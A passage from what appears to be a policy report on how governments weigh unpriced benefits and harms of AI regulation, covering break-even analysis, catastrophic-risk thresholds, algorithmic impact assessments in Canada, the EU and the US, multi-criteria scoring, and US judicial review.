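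Break-even analysis can show how large a missing benefit must be only if the analyst has the whole cost, and the cost estimate here may well be too low. The economists' range of roughly $290 million to $1.7 billion puts the first-year threshold between $10 and $56 per adult. That range leaves out the AI benefits that the draft might have prevented. If the draft had cost the state $10 billion a year in lost gains, the case that Genest and Williams's figures suggest, the threshold would rise by another $328 per adult.

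The $27 is an average over all adults. If only one adult in ten faces a covered decision in a given year, each of them must value the protection at about $270 to produce that average. Whether avoiding an unexplained refusal is worth $270 is a different judgement for a mortgage than for a credit card. The calculation also assumes that the rules work. A right to an explanation is worth little if the explanation is useless, so the protection must be worth $27 per adult even after allowing for that possibility.

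An analyst can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the benefits office could have a person check every refusal before payments stop, at $12 million a year. A household spends 15 hours appealing each wrongful refusal, time worth $300. If the checks prevented half of the 20,000 wrongful refusals, preventing each one would have to be worth $1,200 to justify the expense, which is $900 more than the value of the time. If they prevented only a tenth, it would have to be worth $6,000. Most people would probably accept that sparing a poor family the loss of $2,000 and a fight with officials is worth $1,200, but would hesitate at $6,000. Officials then know that it would be useful to find out how many mistakes the checks catch.

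### Toilets and prisons

The US Department of Justice has used break-even analysis on dignity at least twice. Its 2010 rules on access for disabled people required more floor space in single-user toilet rooms, so that wheelchair users could move onto the toilet from the side, often without help. The Department could put a price on the time this saved, but not on safety, independence and "the avoidance of stigma and humiliation", and without them the requirement failed the cost-benefit test.

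| | Doors that open outwards | Doors that open inwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost not covered by priced benefits | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Visits a year by people who would benefit | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Break-even value per visit | just under 5 cents | about $2.20 |

The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* (2010) concluded that 5 cents a visit was far below what people would pay and that $2.20 was about right or too low. It based both judgements on the Department's experience, without a survey. The first is still convincing, because even if the Department had overestimated the visits tenfold, the threshold would be under 50 cents. The same error would raise the second threshold to $22 a visit, and it is much less obvious that people would pay that much. The case for the whole package did not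 depend on either calculation, since the Department expected the rules together to produce net benefits of $9.3 billion at a 7% discount rate and $40.4 billion at 3%.

Two years later the Department issued standards to prevent sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities. The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) put the cost of full compliance at $468.5 million a year and estimated that more than 209,400 people had been victims in 2008. This time it did put a price on the harm, using $310,000 for an adult victim in the most serious category, based on studies of what the public would pay to reduce crimes such as rape. Another method, which added medical costs to jury awards for pain and suffering, gave $480,000. The figure for juveniles was $675,000.

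The Department had no forecast of how much abuse the standards would prevent, so it calculated how much they would have to prevent to justify their cost. They would break even if they spared about 1,671 people a year, or 0.8% of the victims. The Department repeated the calculation with six combinations of prices and victim counts, and the result stayed between 1,667 and 2,329. Even a reader who thought $310,000 far too low, or found the exercise offensive, could see that the standards needed only a tiny effect to break even.

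The Department also wrote about constitutional rights and human dignity, which it did not price, and said that "these values stand paramount". The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favours stronger regulation, called the analysis gratuitous because the rule would have been the same without it. In the final rule, the Department never used its categories of abuse to explain why it chose one level of protection over another. The criticism is fair about the decision itself, though the small threshold may have helped to defend the standards against complaints about cost.

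### How often one side has no figure

According to OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025), US executive agencies issued 58 major rules in fiscal year 2023. They put a dollar value on both costs and benefits for 19 of them, only costs for ten and only benefits for one. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* states that 36.7% of 30 major rules that year "did not quantify either costs or benefits". That percentage refers to the 11 of those 30 rules for which agencies valued only one side, though the wording could suggest they had estimated nothing.

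A separate, smaller group of rules has neither figure. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government's Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025), which is based on OMB's draft, counts six of them, or 10% of the 58. The share had been higher, at 32 of 108 rules in 2020, 29 of 96 in 2021 and nine of 62 in 2022.

The more important pattern for AI is that when agencies price only one side of a rule, it is usually the costs. OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2024) covers the three years before 2023, in which agencies priced only the costs of 58 rules and only the benefits of three. Including 2023 raises the totals to 68 and four. California's rules on automated decisions and the EU's AI Act fit this pattern. OMB says privacy and human dignity may be large benefits that are hard to price, and a rule that encroaches on them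 may also have unpriced costs.

### The argument over unpriced benefits

Masur and Posner, the two law professors who proposed a price for unemployment, say the missing figures "may be leading to both under- and over-regulation", as quoted in The Regulatory Review. An agency that wants a rule can claim that its unpriced benefits justify any cost, and nobody can check, or it can ignore those benefits if it doesn't want the rule. Masur and Posner think agencies should estimate everything, however roughly.

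American courts have sometimes required agencies to estimate costs that are hard to measure. When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule on mutual fund governance, it said it had no reliable basis for estimating some of the costs. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to "hazard a guess" between competing estimates. But a poor guess can also mislead, as California's inflated forecast of cybercrime losses did. A break-even figure is safer in this respect because it makes clear what the agency doesn't know.

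On dignity, people who accept cost-benefit analysis disagree mainly about whether the difficulty of pricing it is practical or a matter of principle. Bayefsky, a legal scholar, argued in a 2014 *Yale Law Journal* article that agencies should weigh dignity but describe it in words, because pricing it conflicts with what dignity means. Sunstein sees the problem more as a lack of information and has recommended break-even analysis as a way round it. He ran OIRA when the Justice Department wrote both of its rules, and he has cited wheelchair users' access to toilets as a case where benefits without a price helped to justify a rule.

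The two positions are similar in practice. In the toilet calculation, officials need only judge that dignity is worth more than 5 cents, without setting an exact value. Bayefsky's approach would spare them even that comparison, but it would give them no help with the harder case of $2.20.

Other critics would not apply the method to rights at all. Tani, in *The Limits of the Cost-Benefit Worldview*, argues from the history of disability law that even under a gentle version, someone who wins access by showing that it is cheap has accepted that it could properly be refused at some price. Tani also doubts that officials will judge unpriced benefits fairly when the people concerned have long been undervalued by society. She recalls that Lisa Heinzerling, another law professor, said cost-benefit analysis "jumps the shark" with the prison calculation, and that Sunstein himself wrote in 1981 against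 applying a rigid form of the method to civil rights laws.

Tani also draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's point that cost-benefit analysis compares the available options but does not address whether it was wrong for people to face them. For the benefits office, the break-even sum depends on whether claimants would pay $60 for a human decision. It does not address why a family entitled to help should have to pay anything for fair treatment, or why the office's staff were making so many mistakes before the software arrived.

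Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can answer that budgets are limited, and that refusing to compare costs with rights only hides the comparison. An office that must offer every claimant a human decision will have less money for benefits. Tani accepts that she does not show where to draw the line or how to make hard choices without cost-benefit analysis. Her argument works best as a reason to decide some questions by law before doing the analysis. If the law entitles every claimant to a correct decision and a reason for it, an agency can use break-even analysis to help choose how to provide them, but can't use the result to take them away.

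### When the missing number is a probability

For most harms of automated decisions, the events are common and the price is missing. For a catastrophe, such as an AI system that helps someone to release a dangerous virus, the analyst can at least begin to price the deaths but has no record from which to estimate how likely they are. Break-even analysis then solves for the probability:

break-even reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss if the disaster happens

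There is a precedent in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2015 rule requiring food businesses to adopt preventive controls, partly against outbreaks and deliberate contamination, which are sporadic and hard to forecast. According to The Regulatory Review, the agency avoided having to guess precise probabilities by calculating how much illness the rule would have to prevent to justify its costs.

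Take an invented rule on the most powerful AI systems that costs $1 billion a year, and value each death at $13 million.

| Assumed disaster | Loss | The rule passes if it cuts the yearly probability by at least |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage only | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10 million deaths | $130 trillion | 1 in 130,000 |
| Everyone in the United States | $4,400 trillion | 1 in 4.4 million |
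| Everyone on Earth | $107,000 trillion | 1 in 107 million |

The threshold differs by a factor of more than 100,000 between the first row and the last, though the rule and its cost stay the same. Suppose officials think the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year and that the rule would remove a tenth of it, a reduction of 1 in 10,000. The rule fails if the loss is the one in the first row and passes if it is any of the others. Break-even analysis works well when one number is missing, but here the size of the loss is also a guess. An official who reports a single threshold has already made the most important choice, which is how large a loss to assume, so it is more honest to report the whole table.

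The $13 million value of a life is a price for small reductions in risk, which answers the objection that nobody could pay the larger figures. Every American life at $13 million each comes to more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year. But a rule that cut every American's risk of dying by one in a million would be worth $13 to each of them, or about $4.4 billion in all, which the country could afford. The figure leaves out anything lost beyond the individual lives, such as institutions and the people who would have been born later, so the bottom rows are too low by an amount that depends on how much a government owes to future people.

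Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, asked OMB to state in its guidance that agencies must consider catastrophic and existential threats even when they are very unlikely, partly because people tend to underestimate rare disasters. They also wanted a minimum period of analysis, the inclusion of future generations when agencies examine who gains and loses, and in some cases a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm.

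Discounting alone can change the answer. If the disaster with 10 million deaths came 50 years from now, its $130 trillion in harm would be worth about $30 trillion today at 3% and $4.4 trillion at 7%, the two rates in the reinstated 2003 guidance. If the $1 billion is a single payment now, it passes if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 1 in 130,000 with no discounting, 1 in 30,000 at 3%, or 1 in 4,400 at 7%.

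Very large potential losses can justify almost any rule. Nobody can tell a reduction in risk of 1 in 107 million from no reduction, so if officials assume the worst case, any rule that might help will pass a cost-benefit test. Winter and colleagues want better guidance on uncertain models, but that would help only if the models are supported by some evidence. An agency could reasonably refuse to rely on a probability that no test, incident or expert reasoning could change.

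The same arithmetic applies to benefits that a rule might prevent. If the rule also delayed medical AI that would have saved 10,000 lives a year, those lives would add $130 billion to its yearly cost. For a disaster with 10 million deaths, the required reduction in risk would rise from 1 in 130,000 to about 1 in 1,000. AI might also lower some catastrophic risks, for example by spotting a new disease sooner, and analysts would have to count the loss of that protection as a cost of any rule that slowed this work.

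Irreversible decisions need separate treatment. Once a company has published an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run the model), it can't recall the copies. Winter and colleagues cite the release of weights as a possible example of an irreversible decision. They ask for more guidance on what economists call real options, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Delaying release by a year forgoes a year of whatever good the model would do, but the company can still release it afterwards. If tests during that year could show whether the model gives real help to someone making a weapon, the delay would provide evidence about the probability missing from the break-even calculation.

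## What would a structured qualitative assessment add?

Break-even analysis helps less with the benefits office's software, which has several effects without a price, some good and some bad. Some claimants get refusals that nobody explains, while others are relieved to fill in a form instead of facing a hostile official. Analysts usually describe such effects in a few paragraphs after the total, as California's economists did with the benefits of the rules on automated decisions. A reader can't tell from those paragraphs which effects are large, how good the evidence is, or whether the effects influenced the decision.

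A structured qualitative assessment covers the same effects in a fixed format with five parts:

- a list of possible effects that is the same for every proposal, so that officials must address each one or state that it does not arise
- scales for how severe each effect is, how many people it reaches, how likely it is and whether anyone can undo it
- a grade for the evidence, like the four grades from high to very low that many panels writing medical guidelines use
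- a record of whom officials consulted and what those people said
- a rule, fixed in advance, that links the result to the decision.

Part of such an assessment for the benefits office might look like this, with invented ratings.

| Effect | Severity | Reach | Likelihood | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits wrongly stopped | High | 20,000 households a year | Near certain | Usually, but not an eviction | High: test on past cases |
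| No reason given for a refusal | Moderate | Everyone refused | Near certain | Partly | Low: small survey |
| Caseworkers dismissed | High | 600 people, once | Near certain | Partly | Moderate: studies of earlier layoffs |
| Faster answers | Moderate benefit | Up to 1 million claimants a year | Likely | Not applicable | Moderate: short trial |

Suppose the office must either reduce any severe harm that affects more than 10,000 people or explain publicly why it won't. The harm in the first row triggers this rule, so officials could no longer approve the software on its $54 million net benefit alone. The 600 caseworkers fall below the threshold even though their loss is severe, so a good rule would need a second test for serious harm to a small group.

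### What Circular A-4 already asks for

The reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4 includes some of this structure. Under the circular, an agency that can't quantify an effect should explain why and discuss the strengths and limits of its qualitative information. If unquantified effects influence the choice of policy, the agency should explain its reasoning, which could include the nature, timing, likelihood, location and distribution of those effects. The agency should also list all unquantified benefits and costs in a summary table and highlight the most important, for example by how certain, large and reversible they are. When the White House issued the circular, OMB listed a more systematic evaluation of qualitative effects among the significant changes.

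But the circular has no standard list of effects, no common scale and no rule for what follows from a high rating. Each agency decides what goes in its table, so nobody can compare the privacy loss in one analysis with that in another. The circular leaves these choices open because, as both the 2003 and 2023 versions warn, good analysis takes professional judgement and can't be produced by a formula. Robinson considers that warning one of the most important sentences in either version, and thinks the harder task is to help analysts develop the judgement.

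### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has gone furthest towards a formula. A 2019 directive requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. The directive covers any "system, tool or statistical model" used in this way, according to a 2025 Government of Canada guide. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, and the points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The Secretariat's explanation gives the maximum for each area but not the points for each answer, so the scores for the benefits software below are invented.

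| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |

The software scores 98 out of 169, or 58%. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV anything higher, so the software is at Level III, "high impact".

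The level determines the department's duties. At every level, officials must consult lawyers before development, test and monitor the system, and give people a way to challenge decisions. At Levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out. The directive as first adopted also required approval from the department's top official for a Level III system, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for a Level IV system.

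Officials then answer 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. If they score at least 80% of those points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. With 62 points for safeguards, the benefits software's score drops from 98 to 83.3, or 49%. That puts it at Level II, where it can decide claims without a person. With 61 points, it gets no deduction and stays at Level III. That one point could save the office $12 million a year, the cost of having a person check every refusal.

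The scoring also produces some odd results. Questions about consultation carry only ten of the 77 points for safeguards, so an office that consulted nobody could still get the full deduction. Questions about data can add more to the score than questions about the impact on people and the environment. A system with the worst possible answers about its decisions and impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 and be rated Level II.

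Officials who don't know an answer are told to choose the option with the lowest score. If the benefits office had never studied its wrongful refusals and scored 15 fewer impact points as a result, its software would fall to Level II even without any safeguards. HHS made a similar choice when it counted the benefits of its disclosure duties as zero for lack of published evidence.

Still, the questionnaire covers things the standard total left out. Its impact questions are about rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests, and how long a decision's effects last. A wrongful refusal raises the score even though the $2,000 cancels out in a cost-benefit total. But the $60 million saving doesn't affect the score. Faster answers don't either, because officials describe the benefits to claimants but only safeguards can lower the score. The score therefore measures the risks of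 automation without showing whether the present office is worse.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps organise work on claims show a raw score of 30 and a safeguard score of 29. These scores put the system at Level I, at the lower end of the scale, where the directive requires neither peer review nor notice to the people affected.

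### Rights assessments in Europe

The EU's version is a written account without a score. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. So must companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

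- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm happens, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation must send the results to the authority that supervises AI products, using a template that the EU's AI Office must supply. The article does not require ratings, a grade for the evidence, consultation with the people affected, or a conclusion about whether to go ahead. The amending law of 8 July 2026, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, lets organisations refer to the relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them. That saves work but could encourage officials to treat a threat to someone's income as a data problem.

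*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and provides a questionnaire, mainly for public authorities.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a fuller method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements, starting with an analysis of the system and its context. Officials then consult the people affected if appropriate, assess the risks in detail and plan how to reduce them. For each possible harm, they consider four variables:

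- scale, meaning how serious the harm is
- scope, meaning how many people it affects and for how long
- reversibility, meaning how far those people could return to their earlier situation
- probability.

For the benefits office, the scale is high because a household living on $20,000 loses $2,000. The scope is 20,000 households a year. The harm is reversible for a family that wins its appeal quickly but much less so for one that has been evicted. Users choose how to combine the four ratings, and under the guidance they should consider both grave harm to a few people and smaller harm to many.

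The method includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. For example, officials consider whether existing processes would solve the problem better and how much risk AI would add to them. They stop if they conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits or that the use is incompatible with human rights. To answer the questions, officials must also compare the software with the staff it would replace, which Canada's score does not require.

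HUDERIA also ranks responses to harm. Officials should avoid it if possible, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier position, and compensate them only when nothing else works. The compensation test in cost-benefit analysis treats these options as much closer substitutes.

HUDERIA ties a harm's probability to how much good information there is that it will happen, so a common harm that nobody has studied may look improbable. Grading the evidence separately would avoid this. The method is also voluntary and has no legal force.

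### Two American approaches

In the United States, a federal benefits office would have to assess its software under a budget office memo known as M-25-21. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires an impact assessment before an agency uses "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services, and it is presumed to include systems that decide who can get federal benefits. The assessment must cover at least seven things:

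- the purpose of the system and its expected benefit compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and the model
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties of using AI and of not using it
- a schedule for reassessment
- direct costs and expected savings
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help to develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

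Costs, savings and rights therefore appear in one document, which neither Canada's score nor Article 27 requires. The memo has no scale for comparing them, so the official who signs must make the judgement. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put in place minimum safeguards, including testing before launch and a chance to appeal when appropriate. If a high-impact system lacks them, the agency must stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt.

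The memo's definition of AI excludes software "defined only by human-defined rules". Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on income averaging, so the memo probably wouldn't cover it, but Canada's directive would. Canada's wider scope is better for assessing harm to claimants because a simple formula can do as much damage as a machine-learning model.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research organisation that works on technology policy, designed its tables to help regulators decide which uses of AI need attention. Each table of harms has a matching table of benefits. For example, they pair discrimination in hiring, housing and insurance with fairer access to them, and wrongful accusations with less biased sentencing. Users rate each category from 1 to 5 and choose its weight. The tables give AI's benefits as much space as its harms, which few official analyses have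 done.

The ratings are less useful than the list. A system gets a 5 for lost opportunities if its developers have not dealt with bias at all, and a 1 if they have dealt with it adequately. These ratings measure precautions, so a biased tool that screens 50 applicants could get the same rating as one that screens 5 million. The user would have to account for that difference when setting the weight.

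### Which instruments cover workers?

All five instruments cover some software-based decisions about workers, though not the same ones. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to hire, promote or dismiss federal employees is high-impact. Canada extended its directive to departments' internal services in 2023. Article 27 applies to a public employer's hiring software, but most private employers don't have to carry out the assessment.

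Workers whose jobs disappear get much less attention.

| Instrument | Ratings | Evidence | Link to the decision | Displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Points and four levels | No grade; unknown answers get the lowest score | Level sets the duties | Staff changes, in some versions |
| EU, Article 27 | None | No grade | Organisation notifies the authority | Not named |
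| HUDERIA | Four variables | Part of probability | Officials may decide not to use AI | Named |
| M-25-21 | None | Tests and data quality | Official accepts the risk; agency stops if safeguards are missing | Not named |
| SCSP tables | 1 to 5 | No grade | Helps regulators choose what to examine | Named |

HUDERIA lists job displacement among the risks to labour rights. SCSP includes the "devaluation of individual occupation(s)", but its rating depends on whether the system increases existing inequality, so a layoff that affected rich and poor workers equally might get a low score. Versions of Canada's questionnaire have included a question about whether a project will have major effects on the number or roles of staff. Under M-25-21, the wages of the benefits office's 600 dismissed caseworkers, $30 million a year, would appear among the expected savings. The memo contains no instruction to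 compare those savings with the $51 million in earnings that the caseworkers might lose.

A standard list for AI could fix this by adding a line for the people whose work the software replaces. It would cover how many there are, what similar workers lost in past layoffs, and whether the employer offers other jobs. It should also record people who gain work because of the software.

### What happened when governments used them

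Canada has published few assessments. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 under the 2019 directive, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 by August 2024. Those listed on the Government of Canada's open data portal include assessments of systems that support decisions on veterans' disability and mental health benefits.

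By comparison, the federal government's first register of its AI systems, released in November 2025, has 409 entries. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% were for internal use. Many of the 409 probably don't need an assessment because they play no part in decisions about individuals, and some are at an early stage. But an internal tool can still influence which claims an official looks at first, so these numbers don't show how many assessments are missing. The paper also found that the register gives little information about how much discretion staff have, what training they get and how uncertain a system's results are, and it warns that such a register could become a "performative compliance exercise".

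*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined a Canadian system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, comparing the official assessment and its peer review with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Officials described safeguards and limited effects, while applicants tried to work out from one another's cases why they had been refused or were still waiting. The assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting and uncertainty. The researchers used the posts to show that the official list of effects was incomplete. The posts can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are, because people who are unhappy with a decision are probably more likely to post about it.

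There is no well-known case of a Canadian assessment stopping a system, and the public record would probably not show one. Departments publish final results shortly before launch, so a project that officials abandoned after a bad early score might never appear in that record. M-25-21 will produce even less public evidence, because agencies must publish summaries of their waivers but do not have to publish their assessments.

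An assessment might also change a system without stopping it, by making its developers think about harm earlier. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) tested this with 38 students, who took on roles such as product manager and completed one of three existing assessments, including Canada's, for an imagined AI system. Some of them changed their views of the risks and of AI experts' responsibility for dealing with them. The students also found problems with the format and content of the questions. The study was small and its participants had no budget or deadline to protect, so it is weak evidence about government departments.

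### Arbitrary points and interested officials

Critics can fairly call the points arbitrary, because the published method doesn't explain why a decision should be worth up to 8 points and data up to 55. Adding the points also assumes that a more sensitive dataset can make up for a less serious effect on people's lives. Officials have changed the scoring over the years and call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

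Dollar figures can be arbitrary too. California's economists took their 12.6% reduction in cybercrime from a survey that measured something else. But their figure estimated something real, so evidence could show that it was wrong, whereas no evidence could show that 32 points for impact should have been 40, because the points don't measure anything outside the questionnaire. The points are best used to sort systems into those that need more scrutiny and those that don't. A rough score is good enough for that, as long as systems near a boundary get a closer look.

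Departments also assess themselves, and the officials who fill in the form usually want the system. In Australia, officials left the legal problem out of the Robodebt proposal that went to ministers, and they could have left it off a form. A published questionnaire would have made this harder. Canada's includes a question about whether a project needs new legal authority. A question like that would have forced Australian officials to disclose the advice they had received or answer falsely in public. Canada also requires outside or expert review of higher-level systems and, since 2023, publication of the findings before launch. M-25-21 relies on a reviewer from inside the agency, which is weaker protection when the agency's leaders want the savings.

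Officials may also tick boxes without thinking, and that risk grows with the number of questions. Canada's tool has 106. But officials can write a closing paragraph of unquantified benefits just as mechanically, and that paragraph is harder to check. With a fixed list, readers can at least see which questions officials answered carelessly. The EU's rights agency, FRA, called for effective assessments of high-risk AI after interviewing developers, users and experts in five countries.

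Economists are most likely to object that these instruments don't show whether reducing a harm is worth the cost. Canada's Level III requires a person to make the final decision, regardless of whether that costs $1 million or $100 million. The European Commission's ratings of its options for the AI Act had the same weakness.

### Scoring unlike effects together

Multi-criteria analysis is a method for making that comparison without putting a price on every effect. The analyst lists the options and the criteria that matter, then scores each option on each criterion, usually from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. Each criterion gets a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. An option's total is

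total = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

Suppose the benefits office can keep its present staff, use the software alone, or use the software and have a person check every refusal. As in the original example, the staff make no mistakes. The software alone has a standard net benefit of $54 million and wrongly refuses 20,000 households. The checks cost $12 million, prevent half of the wrongful refusals and save $3 million in appeals, so the third option has a net benefit of $45 million. The scores for the last two criteria are invented.

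| Criterion | Weight | Staff only | Software alone | Software with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit in money | 40% | 0 | 100 | 83 |
| Avoiding wrongful refusals | 30% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Reasons and human attention | 15% | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 15% | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Weighted total | | 45 | 55 | 69 |

The software with checks ranks first, although the software alone has the larger net benefit in money. The result depends on the weights, so the analyst should test them. If the other three criteria keep their relative importance, the software with checks ranks first whenever money has a weight between about 15% and 68%. Officials who disagree about the weight of money within that range could still agree on the option.

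The weights need care because they depend on how much these particular options differ. Money has a weight of 40% here because the options differ by $54 million. If they differed by $1 million, that weight would be far too high, however much the official cared about money in general. Adding an expensive fourth option would widen the money scale and change what every weight means, so the analyst would have to set the weights again. The money total already includes the time households spend on appeals, so the criterion for wrongful refusals should cover only the other harm to households.

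Multi-criteria analysis still implies prices. If $54 million has a weight of 40% and 20,000 wrongful refusals have a weight of 30%, avoiding all the refusals is worth $40.5 million, or about $2,000 each. An economist might say the office should have estimated that figure openly. A defender of the method could answer that many officials find it easier to compare two outcomes than to name a price, and that the analyst can calculate the implied price afterwards and ask whether they accept it. The analyst should publish the implied price, because otherwise the weights could hide a value judgement, just as distributional weights can.

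Whoever chooses the weights has great influence over the result. Treasury officials might give money a weight of 70%, so the software alone would score highest, while claimants might give it 10% and prefer the staff. An office could ask both groups and publish both results. This would also give claimants more influence than a consultation whose results officials only have to record.

The money total would stay as it is, with the multi-criteria table beside it. A reader could then see that checking refusals lowers the net benefit by $9 million, from $54 million to $45 million, and see what the office would get in return. The table should not replace the total, because a score of 69 doesn't show whether the software is affordable or whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

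A weighted total also lets a large enough saving outweigh any harm, which is a serious defect when the harm violates someone's rights. The office can prevent this by setting minimum standards before it scores anything, much as HUDERIA rules out uses that are incompatible with human rights. If the law entitled every refused claimant to a reason and a decision by a person, the office would remove the software-only option from the table. That would leave the staff and the software with checks, and the latter would score higher if money had a weight of more than about 15%.

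## When does the analysis decide anything about AI?

The benefits office could publish every table described so far and still buy whichever software it liked. A better analysis changes a decision only if officials have to act on it or outsiders can use it to challenge them. In the United States, both conditions depend on the type of government decision, and many decisions about AI require no analysis.

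### What a court can enforce

By their own terms, Executive Orders 12866 and 13563 create no right that anyone can enforce in court. If an agency leaves dignity out of its analysis, the people affected can't sue it for violating the orders. Only the White House can require the agency to comply, and it may choose not to.

Courts can intervene on other grounds. Some statutes direct an agency to consider particular economic effects, and an appeals court applied one of them when it made the Securities and Exchange Commission estimate a rule's costs. The Administrative Procedure Act applies much more broadly. It lets judges cancel a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave no adequate reasons.

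In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should have considered cost before deciding to regulate toxic pollution from power plants. Congress had told EPA to limit mercury and other toxic pollutants from the plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and EPA made that finding without considering cost. In its regulatory impact analysis, EPA estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and that cutting the toxic pollutants would bring benefits of $4 million to $6 million a year. The estimated benefits rose to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year when EPA included other pollutants that the plants would also cut. EPA conceded that this analysis had played no part in its finding.

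The ruling lets agencies choose how to weigh costs, as SCOTUSblog explains, so they may consider effects that have no price. The Court also took a broad view of cost, writing that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost". A company could cite that sentence to argue that an agency must consider the medical AI its rule would delay, and a patients' group could cite it to argue that an agency must consider what people lose when it repeals a safeguard.

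EPA's next decisions show how much still depends on which benefits officials accept. The agency considered the cost and reaffirmed its finding in 2016. It withdrew the finding in 2020, relying mainly on a comparison of the cost with the $4 million to $6 million, and restored the finding in 2023.

In a later case, *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. US Department of Commerce* (2023), an appeals court struck down a federal fisheries agency's requirement that charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico carry devices that constantly reported their position to the government. The boat owners won without having to put a dollar value on their privacy, partly because the agency had not answered their privacy objections or rationally weighed costs against benefits.

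A figure still helps in court, because judges look for reasons in the agency's own record. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) argues that rules with high-quality analysis are therefore harder to undo. Anyone who challenged HHS's repeal of the disclosure duties for health software could point to the agency's earlier estimate of up to $3 billion from better sepsis detection, and HHS would have to defend dropping that estimate. People harmed by AI that no agency regulates are in a weaker position, since courts seldom order an agency to write a rule that Congress has not required.

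Congress can also tell agencies to ignore cost. In *Michigan*, the Court accepted that when a statute directs EPA to regulate based on a factor that excludes cost, judges should not read cost into the statute. A statute entitling every benefit claimant to a decision by a person could work the same way.

### Routes around the analysis

Legislation is the most important route, because the executive orders bind agencies and not Congress. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates what a bill would do to the federal budget, but nobody has to estimate its net benefit. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes online platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including ones made with AI. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes it as the only major AI bill Congress had passed since ChatGPT appeared. In September 2026, Senate negotiators had a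 draft of a much larger bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the bill covered California's rules on automated decisions, Congress could override them without estimating what Californians would lose.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also sets AI policy through memos. It did not need a regulatory impact analysis to issue M-25-21, which sets the safeguards for federal agencies' own high-impact AI, or to decide which safeguards to leave out.

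Procurement needs even less analysis. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. At that price, agencies have little reason to ask whether the purchase is worth the money, and the price doesn't reflect how the software will affect employees or the public.

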